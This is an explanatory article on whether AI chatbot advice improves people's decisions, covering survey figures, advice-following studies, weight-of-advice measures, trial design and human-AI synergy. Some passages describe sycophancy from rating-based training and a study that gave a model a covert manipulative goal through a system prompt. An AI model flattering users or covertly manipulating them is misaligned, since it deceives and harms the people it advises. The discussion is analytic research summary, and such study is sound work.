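# Does AI advice improve human decisions, and how much control do AI models have over their users?

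## What AI advice is and why following it differs from benefiting from it

AI advice is a recommendation from a computer program about what a particular person should do. Much of it now comes from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary language. People ask them about matters they might once have taken to a friend, a doctor or a bank, and researchers have begun to run trials to study the effects of this advice.

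Suppose a nurse is offered a job at a private clinic. The pay is better, but the hours are worse and she likes the people on her ward. She explains this to a chatbot and asks whether to accept. The chatbot recommends accepting and gives reasons, and a month later she has moved. Her move doesn't show whether the advice changed her decision, since she may have made up her mind before asking, or whether she is better off than she would have been on the ward. These are separate questions, because the chatbot may have persuaded her to take a job she hates, or it may have given her excellent advice to do what she had already decided to do.

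A high rate of advice-following does not by itself prove that chatbots are useful or that they have power over the people who use them. The two questions are easy to confuse because a high rate can look like proof of either.

### How many people ask

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week (Rocha, 2026, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*). In February the number was a little over 900 million (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). The count is OpenAI's own and may be too high, because OpenAI has acknowledged that someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, 2026, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*).

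Surveys avoid that problem. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half use chatbots, and about a quarter use them daily. One in ten use them for emotional support, as do one in five adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). A fifth use them for medical advice. Good Morning America reported that last figure as a share of chatbot users, but it is a share of all adults. Since 51% of adults use no chatbot (The Next Web, 2026), the share among users is about 40%.

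Estimates of how often people ask AI for personal advice depend heavily on what counts as advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000, one per user. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives, as in "Should I…?", rather than for facts or general opinions. Health made up 27% of those requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT put "guidance" at 28.3%, but that category also includes tutoring and how-to questions.

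Both percentages are shares of conversations rather than people. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) estimates from consumer surveys and usage data that up to 20% of users regularly ask for personal advice. Applied to OpenAI's audience, that gives a rough upper limit of 240 million people.

### Where the advice comes from

Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer tunes those numbers on a huge body of text until the program predicts well which words come next, then trains it further to answer questions. The model composes its reply to the nurse piece by piece, using patterns in the training text and what she has told it. It has no file of approved career advice to draw on, though many models can search the web.

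The model usually receives more text than her message. Whoever deploys it can add a system prompt before the message, with standing instructions that the user normally never sees. A pension company might use one to keep its chatbot on the subject of pensions. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) used one to give Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal before it talked to volunteers about policy, money or health.

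Developers also train models on ratings. They collect several replies to the same question, have users, paid raters or another model judge which is best, and adjust the model to make replies of that kind more likely. For recent versions of Claude, Anthropic had the model write pairs of replies to invented relationship problems while a separate copy graded them against the company's written principles. Replies are usually rated as soon as they are written, so the ratings don't reflect whether the nurse likes the clinic six months later. Training on users' ratings therefore rewards advice that pleases users when they read it. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and side with what they already think or want.

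### Advice, influence and control

Unlike information, advice suggests a course of action to a particular person, who remains free to refuse it. For example, "take the offer" is advice, while the typical salary at private clinics is information. The two overlap, since a well-chosen fact can influence someone as much as any recommendation, and a diagnosis or forecast works as advice once somebody has to act on it.

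A decision is a choice between options that are actually open to the person, nearly always including carrying on as before. An intention to act is weaker than a decision. Luettgau and colleagues asked people right after a chat whether they meant to follow the advice, then asked two to three weeks later whether they had.

The advice-following rate is the share of people who did, or say they did, what the adviser suggested. When the answer is a number, researchers can use a finer measure called weight of advice, which runs from 0 for advice ignored to 1 for advice adopted in full. Reliance means acting on advice. Overreliance means acting on wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice.

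An adviser's influence is the difference between what people believe or do with its advice and what they would have believed or done without it. A following rate leaves out that comparison. In a trial by Luettgau and colleagues, run at the UK AI Security Institute, 75.6% of people who had discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, later said they had followed its advice. Among people assigned to chat about their hobbies instead, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The difference of 16 percentage points is between two kinds of conversation, so it cannot show what people would have done without a chatbot.

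Chat logs alone are weaker evidence, because they contain no comparison group. Anthropic's researchers write that they could not answer two questions from their logs: "did Claude change anyone's mind, and who would they have asked instead?"

Control is influence that reliably moves people to an outcome chosen by the model or by whoever instructs it, even against their own aims. Suppose a chain of clinics pays for the nurse's chatbot and writes a system prompt telling it to fill vacancies. If 55 out of 100 nurses accept a job when 50 would have accepted anyway, the chatbot has influence. Showing control would require nearly all of them to accept, including those with good reason to stay in their current jobs, and nearly all of them to refuse once the chain rewrote the prompt to discourage applicants.

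### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and deference

Influence can work in different ways, and the size of an effect does not show which one produced it. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, and divide it by method. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers facts and reasons, so it succeeds only if the listener finds the case sound after examining it. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or degrades the listener's ability to reason, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. A chatbot persuades the nurse rationally if it shows her how the two pension schemes compare, but manipulates her if it invents a deadline so that she will stop thinking.

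The word "deliberately" is awkward to apply to a language model because nobody can directly inspect its intentions, if it has any. Akbulut and colleagues instead count manipulative cues in the model's messages under two system prompts, one that calls for such cues and one that supplies only the covert goal. They also measure how far people's beliefs and behaviour shift, and call this measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments and manipulative cues may both have contributed to the shift.

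Coercion forcibly restricts what a person can choose. A chatbot that only talks has little means of doing this, but an employer's system that freezes the nurse's holiday pay until she signs would be coercive. Nudging is milder. It changes how the options are presented, for example by making one the default.

Simple deference doesn't require the adviser to use any technique. The nurse accepts the recommendation because she thinks the chatbot is reliable, and she never weighs the reasons. People often treat pharmacists this way, mostly to their benefit. But people who defer to a chatbot do so just as much when the quality of its advice drops or somebody rewrites its system prompt. A population that defers would follow advice at very high rates even if no model had persuaded anyone.

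Whether advice persuades by fair means is also separate from whether it benefits the person. An adviser can trick somebody into a sensible pension, or lead them by honest argument into a poor one. According to Akbulut and colleagues, manipulation always does "process harm", because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation, but it does "outcome harm" only if it works and the change is bad for the person. EU law leans towards outcomes, since Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

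### Right or wrong, followed or not

Where a question has a right answer, advice and response combine in four ways.

| | The person acts on it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Justified reliance: a gain, if the person would otherwise have chosen wrongly | Underreliance: a missed gain, if the person's own choice is wrong |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance: a loss, if the person would otherwise have chosen rightly | Justified rejection: the person's own choice stands, good or bad |

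A following rate adds up the two cells in the left-hand column, one of which holds all the gains and the other all the losses. A little arithmetic shows how much this hides. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the adviser is right, *h* the share in which the person alone would be right, and *f* the share in which the person follows the advice. If people follow good and bad advice equally often, and otherwise keep to their own answer, their accuracy changes by

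*f* × (*a* − *h*).

If people are right 60% of the time on their own and follow advice 75% of the time, an adviser who is right 80% of the time raises their accuracy by 15 percentage points, while one who is right 40% of the time lowers it by 15 points. The rate at which people follow advice multiplies the difference in accuracy between the adviser and the person, so a high rate helps only when the advice is better than what people would have done without it.

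Most people are somewhat selective about which advice they follow, which changes the calculation. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time alone and their adviser is right 50% of the time. If they accept 90% of the adviser's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, they follow it 60% of the time and their accuracy rises by 9 percentage points. If they follow it just as often but indiscriminately, their accuracy falls by 6 points. Both calculations assume that the person's own judgement is equally good whether the adviser is right or wrong. An adviser who is less accurate than the person can therefore still help, if the person can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

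Most decisions have better and worse options rather than right and wrong ones, so advice can only be judged against what the person would have chosen without it. Recommending a mediocre savings account is poor advice for someone with a good financial planner, but excellent advice for someone about to put all their money into a friend's restaurant. The standard therefore depends on what other help people have. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals. Others told Claude that they were asking an AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. Without a chatbot, these people may have to guess at something like a medication dose.

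### What counts as a better decision

Accuracy is the easiest standard to apply. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants a selection from 30 decision tasks, some with an unambiguously correct answer and others that depend on the participant's own preferences. Talking to an AI model improved accuracy on the tasks with a correct answer by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain that would move a median participant to about the 55th percentile of those who had no chat.

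Payoff, usually money, is the natural standard for judging an investment or a business plan, and an experimenter can make it real by paying participants according to what they choose. But a foolish bet sometimes wins by luck, so only averages over many people or many rounds are very informative. The person may also want something other than money. One of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks is the dictator game, in which a participant decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. A participant who gives nothing earns the most, but it would be odd to conclude that advice to be generous made the decision worse.

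Participants who had talked to the model also felt more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, whether or not the task had a correct answer. People can feel surer of a choice that is no better, and researchers can check confidence against accuracy only when a correct answer exists.

The nurse's question is of the second kind. She has to weigh pay against hours and colleagues, and there is no correct answer for how much each should matter to her. We can only ask her later how she is doing, or whether she regrets the move. Regret is an unreliable measure because she has lived only one of the two lives she is comparing. Well-being changes for many reasons besides the job, so we can learn little from one person's score, and a randomly chosen comparison group is essential. Luettgau and colleagues had such a group. Two to three weeks after the conversations, they found no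 lasting difference in well-being between people who had received personal advice and people who had talked about their hobbies, though that is a short time in which to judge a change of job.

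## How to measure influence and improvement

To find out whether advice changed anything, an evaluator compares people who received it with similar people who did not. The evaluator must choose which decision to study, how to form the groups, what to record, how many people to recruit, and how long to wait before following up. A mistake in any of these choices can make useless advice look helpful or make an adviser's influence look smaller than it is.

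### The decision

An experimenter can let people bring their own problems or give everyone the same one. The nurse cares about her own job offer, but nobody else in the trial has that offer, so there is nothing to score her choice against. A set task solves this but may bore people. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a decent compromise. It recruited 400 employed South Koreans who already had to choose investments for a workplace pension, and asked them to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products. They received a bonus that depended on how well the portfolio performed.

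The task also determines whether the evaluator can measure improvement. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other, meaning that no sensible investor would prefer the worse fund. Anyone who switches to the worse fund because of advice has made a mistake, whatever their financial goals. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants were asked how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. As in the dictator game, no split is correct, so the experiment measures influence but not improvement.

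The task must also leave room for people to do better. If 97% of participants would pick the better fund without advice, perfect advice can raise that share by only 3 percentage points.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Psychologists usually measure an adviser's pull on one person with the judge-advisor procedure. The "judge" is the person deciding. She gives a first answer on her own, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as her first. Her weight of advice is

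(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose she guesses that a boiler repair will cost £100. A chatbot estimates £160, and she settles on £130. She has moved £30 across a £60 gap, so the weight is 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stuck to £100 and 1 if she had switched to £160.

The formula doesn't include the true cost. If the bill comes to £150, the advice has cut her error from £50 to £20, but if it comes to £105, the advice has raised her error from £5 to £25. The weight is 0.5 in both cases, so an evaluator has to calculate the change in error separately to measure improvement.

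The best weight depends on who is more accurate. If the person and the adviser both err at random, independently and without leaning high or low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

*V*ₚ / (*V*ₚ + *V*ₐ),

where *V*ₚ is the variance of the person's errors and *V*ₐ the variance of the adviser's. Two equally good estimates should get equal weight, 0.5. If the adviser's errors are typically half the size of the person's, their variance is a quarter as large and the best weight is 0.8. People tend to fall short of this. Choi and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that people move towards advice from others but lean too heavily on their own first judgement. When the advice comes from an algorithm, the weight they give it responds only weakly to which of the two is better informed. A press release, University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*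 (2026), describes a similar shortfall in how people combine good advice with their own judgement.

Weight of advice is unreliable when the advice is close to the first answer. If the nurse guesses £100, the chatbot estimates £101 and she settles on £103, her weight is 3. If she settles on £98, it is −2. Small revisions can therefore produce extreme weights, and if the advice is exactly £100, the formula divides by zero. Researchers can drop such cases or limit the values to between 0 and 1, but both methods discard information. Advice that agrees with her guess may also make her certain enough to skip a second quote, and the weight doesn't measure that influence.

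Averages can also hide differences in how people respond to advice. A mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway towards the advice, or from one in which half the people adopt it in full and the rest ignore it. Suppose a chatbot tells people to double their usual dose of a drug, when one and a half times that dose is safe but twice is dangerous. The advice would endanger half of the second group but nobody in the first.

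The procedure can also overestimate the adviser's influence, because some people would have changed their answer anyway after a second look. It can underestimate that influence too, because writing down a first answer may make people reluctant to abandon it, and in ordinary life many people ask a chatbot before they have any answer of their own.

Choi and colleagues avoided the second-look problem by randomly giving half their participants an aggressive portfolio recommendation and half a conservative one, both written by OpenAI models. They then scored each final portfolio on a scale from 0 (the conservative recommendation) to 1 (the aggressive one). Both groups had the same chance to reconsider, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes any general tendency to revise. The averages differed by about 0.37, or 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. Four in five participants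 revised their choice, and nearly all of those moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. Adding a short written rationale made no detectable difference.

The same experiment shows that advice can influence decisions without detectably improving them. People who saw the aggressive portfolio took on more risk and could expect higher returns, but the two groups did not differ detectably in their Sharpe ratios, which measure the return a portfolio earns for each unit of risk.

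### The comparison group

Random assignment matters because people who seek out a chatbot differ from people who don't. They may be younger, more worried or closer to a decision, and a simple comparison would mix those differences with the effect of the advice. Random assignment balances these differences across the groups on average. The evaluator still has to decide what the comparison group should do, and that choice determines which effect the study measures.

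| The comparison group | The question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Decides with no adviser (no-advice control) | What difference does access to the AI make overall? | Whether the advice did it, or the facts, or the extra time spent thinking |
| Reads static information | What does a conversation add to a page of facts? | How far the page itself moved people |
| Chats with an AI about something unrelated (active control) | What does the advice add to the experience of chatting? | What people would have done without a chatbot |
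| Talks to a human adviser | Does an AI move or help people more than a person does? | Whether either is better than no advice |

A chatbot that has a large influence compared with no information may show only a small one compared with static information, especially if that information is persuasive too. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards that favoured one side, just as they told the chatbot to argue for one side. Their results therefore measure how much more a one-sided conversation influences people than one-sided cards do.

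A chat about an unrelated topic is most useful as a comparison when the outcome is something like mood or well-being, which any friendly conversation might improve. The UK AI Security Institute used chats about hobbies for this purpose in its trial of personal advice.

When AI is compared with a human adviser, the result can depend heavily on who the human is. Maier and colleagues used other participants from the same online recruitment service, who had no special knowledge of charities. These advisers wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while the chatbot, ChatGPT-5.5, wrote 525. Using a professional fundraiser or the participant's sister would have been a different test. Participants may also doubt what they are told about their adviser, which can distort the comparison. The researchers promised that there was no deception, but only 64% of the people talking to a human believed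 them. The donation results were the same when the researchers looked only at those who did.

Maier and colleagues also included a control group that received no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Without the control group, we could not tell whether the two kinds of adviser had worked equally well or equally badly.

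### The outcome

Evaluators can record what people think, what they say they will do, what they say they have done, what they choose when money is at stake, or what they do in their own lives. The outcomes later in this list are generally harder to collect and to fake.

Attitudes are the easiest outcome to measure. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then to commit to an action in principle, and finally to commit money. The later tasks matter because a chatbot's effect on attitudes can be uncorrelated with its effect on behaviour. A stated intention ("I'll accept the job") is closer to behaviour, but it doesn't bind the person to act. Self-reports cover actions in real life but rely on the person's memory and honesty. An incentivised decision has real consequences but usually involves a small sum and an artificial task.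 Observed action, such as a change in a pension account's records, is the strongest evidence, but it is rare because researchers need access to the records and a randomly chosen comparison group.

Participants often guess what an experiment is about and give the answer they think the researchers want. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because someone whom a chatbot has just urged to buy a fund knows which answer would count as success, while someone in the no-advice group doesn't. The bias is worst for attitudes and intentions, since participants lose nothing by agreeing. Making their pay depend on their choices helps, because they can then lose money by trying to please the researchers, though a few pence may not be enough. Asking about the outcome later, in a survey that doesn't mention the chatbot, also helps.

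Faulty recall mainly affects self-reported action. Three weeks after a chatbot tells her to cut down on coffee, the nurse may remember intending to do so as having done it, or credit the chatbot with a plan she already had. People who received a definite recommendation probably make such errors more often than the other group, because they have a specific action to misremember, so the errors won't largely cancel when the evaluator compares the groups. Recording people's plans before the conversation at least means the evaluator doesn't have to rely on their memory of what they originally intended.

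Paying participants changes how they attend to advice. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges with the chatbot, while someone at home might read two lines and close the window, so a paid trial can overstate the influence of a long argument. It can also understate influence, since people may think less hard about a made-up investment than about their own savings. A bored participant may ignore the advice or copy it. It is hard to tell which way a trial is biased without testing the same advice in ordinary use.

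### How many people

Suppose people choose correctly 60% of the time on their own, and an evaluator wants to know whether advice raises this to 65%. In a small trial, luck could easily produce or hide a gap of that size. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that if the improvement is real, the trial has an 80% chance of finding it. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

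*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 0.60 and 0.65. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The first factor is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.2275 = 0.4675, and the denominator is 0.05² = 0.0025. The formula gives about 1,470 people per group, or 2,940 in all.

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so small effects require very large trials. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% would take only about 350 people per group, while detecting a rise from 60% to 62% would take more than 9,000. A trial with 100 people per group would usually miss a 5-point improvement, so finding no improvement would be only weak evidence that there was none.

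The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues is an example. Although the paper's full title ends "but neither changes incentivised behaviour", its figures imply that the chatbot's effect, compared with no advice, could plausibly be anywhere between a £10 fall in donations and a £1 rise. The trial had 150 people per group and 80% power only for differences of about £8 or more. It gives good reason to doubt that the chatbot made people much more generous, but it cannot rule out that the chatbot cut donations by a third. In the researchers' additional analysis, the data were only about 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot had no effect as if it had one, which they call weak evidence.

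Recording people's first answer as well as their final one can make a trial much more sensitive. People differ widely in how much they want to give, which makes the effect of advice hard to detect. In the two groups that had an adviser, the amount people first proposed accounted for roughly 70% of the variation in what they finally chose. Adjusting for it would give the same precision with about a third as many people. But the no-advice group made only one decision, so the researchers could not make this adjustment in the most important comparison, between advice and no advice.

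Advice can also influence people in opposite directions without changing the average. If it persuades generous people to keep more and selfish people to give more, the two effects may cancel out. Evaluators should therefore check how much each person's answer changed, and whether the final answers are more or less spread out than those of the comparison group.

### Reading the size of an effect

Researchers report effects in several units, and the choice can make the same result look large or small. A rise from 60% to 65% is 5 percentage points, or about 8% of the starting 60%. Headlines often confuse percentage points with percent.

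Standard deviations are useful when a scale has no obvious meaning, as with a trust score. A standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from the average. Participants in the donation experiment rated the chatbot 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human advisers. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chatbot's average rating was higher than about 82% of the ratings the human advisers received. The £4.60 gap in donations between the chatbot group and the no-advice group was only about 0.19 standard deviations.

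The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At 60% the odds are 1.5, and at 65% they are about 1.86, so the odds ratio is 1.86 divided by 1.5, or 1.24. When events are common, it is easy to misread an odds ratio as how many times more likely one event is than another. The chatbot suggested a specific sum to donate in 63.9% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 33.3%. The chatbot was a little less than twice as likely to name a sum, but the odds ratio is about 3.5. It is safest to look for the two underlying percentages.

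### Waiting to see what happens

The timing of the follow-up should match the decision. An effect measured a minute after the conversation may be gone by morning, while other effects take time to appear, as when someone needs a month to find a new job. A day is long enough to see whether somebody bought a train ticket. The results of a pension choice may not be known for decades, so researchers have to use a substitute such as the expected return.

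More people drop out when the wait before the second survey is longer. If a fifth of participants don't answer it, the evaluator has to recruit about 1,840 people per group to end up with 1,470. Dropout is a worse problem if the people who regret taking the advice are the most likely to leave, because the remaining answers will then make the advice look better than it was.

When a study gives people advice that may be bad, ethics limits how long researchers can wait before correcting it. Akbulut and colleagues ended each session with a video, a written explanation and a quiz to check that participants had understood. This was right, because the study had exposed people to one-sided arguments and, in some groups, to manipulation. But once researchers correct false impressions, they cannot find out how long those impressions would have lasted.

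### Why stated distrust is a poor measure

What people say about AI advisers in general is a poor guide to how much the advice influences them, so asking people whether they trust AI can't replace an experiment, even though it would cost far less.

Older studies seemed to conflict over whether people resist or welcome advice from algorithms. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion". People who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it forecast better than a human. The same group later found that people resisted less if they could adjust the algorithm's answer. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation", in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. The 2015 experiments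 had people choose which forecaster to rely on, while the 2019 experiments mostly used the judge-advisor procedure. Someone can prefer a human adviser and still give a machine's estimate a lot of weight after seeing it.

Surveys of preference find an aversion to advice from machines, usually a mild one. In *Robo-investment aversion*, a 2020 paper, participants chose human over computer advice on stocks in 57.3% of cases. In *Me vs. the machine?*, a 2025 paper, participants rated their preference on ten topics from 0 (prefer AI) to 100 (prefer a human), and the average was 63. They preferred humans most strongly for dating and relationships, and leaned towards AI only for technology.

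The aversion to AI advice shrinks when people see the answers. In research reported by Knowledge at Wharton, 72% of one group said they would not prefer an AI's response, compared with 53% of people who saw the responses labelled by source and 46% of people who saw them unlabelled. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, participants likewise rated AI advisers as less competent than human ones but did not rate their advice as worse.

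A survey of which adviser people prefer can misidentify the one who influences them more. *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) describes three experiments with 1,176 people, who received investment recommendations from ChatGPT or from a financial professional. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. But when other participants could choose their adviser, most picked the professional.

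Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's in London, tested whether people who prefer human advisers are less influenced by AI advice, in work published in 2026 in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. According to Antipov (2026), in *Ненавидите нейросети?*, they ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people, who could win or lose real money on investments. Participants first said whether they would rather have a human or an AI adviser, and most chose a human. They then picked an amount to invest, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned adviser, and could change the amount. In all three experiments, AI advice influenced them about as much as human advice did. In the one experiment that also measured trust, people who trusted AI less more strongly preferred a human adviser, but AI advice influenced them no less.

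An earlier poster, *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023), gives more detail on two experiments of this kind, with 138 and 578 people. In the first, the average weight of advice over 32 rounds of investing was 0.43, meaning that participants moved a little less than halfway from their initial answer towards the advice. They slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference. Those with a strong preference gave more weight to their favoured kind of adviser, but asking participants directly whether they intended to take the advice predicted their behaviour better. Stated views can therefore help predict behaviour, but the question has to be about the advice at hand.

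Other studies find that the source of advice matters. In an experiment described in University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024), 3,600 Americans saw stock market forecasts from human analysts, AI systems or both, and favoured the human ones. A meta-analysis summarised in American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* also found a strong advantage for human advice. In a retirement investment task covered by a 2024 review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, people's use of AI advice depended on how expert and trustworthy they thought the firm behind it was. Musso and Kappes offer an explanation that fits most of these findings. People may dislike AI for reasons largely unrelated to whether a particular recommendation seems sound, so the dislike affects them less once they see a recommendation that looks useful.

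Users' scepticism about AI does not protect them reliably enough for evaluators to skip testing. Musso and Kappes did not check whether the AI's investment advice was good, so their participants may have moved their money towards better or worse investments.

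## When a person with AI advice does better than either alone

Comparing people's decisions with and without AI advice shows whether the advice helps, but not whether the person adds anything to it. To find that out, an evaluator also has to measure how well the AI does alone. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the same person alone, while synergy means that they also do better than the AI alone. Synergy is harder to achieve when the AI is good, because the person has to improve on it by overruling it in the right cases.

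### The arithmetic of switching

Take a decision with two options, one of them right. The person forms a view, sees the AI's answer and then decides. Assume that if the two agree, the person keeps the shared answer. Advice then matters only when they disagree, and in that case exactly one of them is right. Let *r*₁ be the chance that the person switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right, and *r*₀ the chance that the person switches when it is wrong. The person's accuracy with advice is

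P(both right) + P(only AI right) × *r*₁ + P(only person right) × (1 − *r*₀).

A low *r*₁ is underreliance and a high *r*₀ is overreliance.

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and their errors are independent, so the AI is also right on 80% of the questions the person gets wrong. Both are right in 56% of cases, only the AI in 24%, only the person in 14%, and neither in 6%. If the person switches to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where only the AI is right and 40% of the cases where only the person is right, their accuracy is 0.56 + 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.6 = 78.8%.

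| AI alone | Switches when AI is right (*r*₁) | Switches when AI is wrong (*r*₀) | Person with advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 40% | 78.8% | Better than the person, worse than the AI |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 85.0% | Better than both |
| 95% | 60% | 40% | 85.7% | Better than the person, much worse than the AI |

With the 95%-accurate AI, the person switches exactly as often as with the first AI and gets more answers right, but scores more than nine percentage points lower than the AI would alone. Only the AI is right in 28.5% of cases, and only the person in 3.5%, so the person has far more chances to reject a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Even someone who never accepted wrong advice would have to accept about 88% of the right advice they disagreed with to match this AI.

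Rearranging the formula gives two conditions. Advice helps the person if

P(only AI right) × *r*₁ > P(only person right) × *r*₀,

and the person improves on the AI if

P(only person right) × (1 − *r*₀) > P(only AI right) × (1 − *r*₁).

The second condition means that the person must overrule the AI rightly more often than wrongly. If people switch to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy with advice always falls between their accuracy alone and the AI's. Synergy therefore requires some ability to tell good advice from bad.

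Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that when the AI is more accurate than the person, this second condition is necessary and sufficient for synergy, provided people keep the answers on which they and the AI agree. They then examined seven sets of clinical decisions and found synergy in the three where doctors alone were more accurate than the AI alone, but not in the four where the AI was more accurate. They call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. They may be right, but the table above shows that synergy becomes harder to reach as the AI improves even if people behave as before, so the pattern alone is weak evidence that the doctors had become less willing to correct the AI.

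*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports real switching rates from more than 41,000 decisions in ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When only the AI was right (21% of cases), people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When only the person was right (13% of cases), they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Putting these averages into the formula gives an accuracy of about 74% with advice, compared with 69% for people alone. People were good at resisting wrong advice, but they also resisted right advice, and would have matched the AI's accuracy if they had accepted right advice about half the time instead of a third.

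The formula also depends on how much the person's and the AI's errors overlap. If the AI were right on every question that the person gets right, the person could never improve on it. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking 144 people to identify objects in distorted photographs with help from one of two AIs. Alone, each AI made errors on 26.7% of the pictures, and people on about 30%. People made errors on 24.7% of the pictures with help from an ordinary image classifier, but on 14.6% with help from an AI trained to do well on pictures that people find hard. An AI that makes different mistakes from its user can thus be a much better adviser than an equally accurate one that makes the same mistakes.

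### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

The best-known evidence on synergy is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many earlier ones. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, then followed the citations to and from the ones they found. Papers qualified if they reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together, with enough statistics to calculate the size of the effect. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effects between them.

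The effects are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A positive number means the person with AI did better than the comparison.

| Person with AI, compared with… | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| the better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| the better of the two, when deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
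| the better of the two, when creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| the better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| the better of the two, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, then, there was augmentation but no synergy. People did better with AI than without it, but giving each task entirely to the person or the AI, whichever was better at it, would have produced better results.

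"Deciding" here means choosing from a fixed set of options, and "creating" means producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two was statistically significant, but the gain for creating rests on only 34 effects and could well be zero. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release, overstated the result by saying that for many creative tasks, people and AI together often did better than either alone. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that creative work has both inspired and routine parts, which people and AI can divide between them, whereas in most decision tasks the person and the AI each produce a complete answer and the person picks one.

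Whether people with AI advice did better than either alone depended most on which of the two was more accurate alone. One of the pooled studies tested several tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points lower than if they had accepted all of its answers. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

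Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. This is plausible, since someone who can't recognise a fake review has little basis for judging whether the AI is right to call one fake. But part of the difference is arithmetic, because whichever of the two is more accurate has more right answers for the other to overturn. Both tasks left room for synergy. If the errors were independent, the person, the AI or both would have been right about 88% of the time on the hotel reviews and 95% of the time on the birds.

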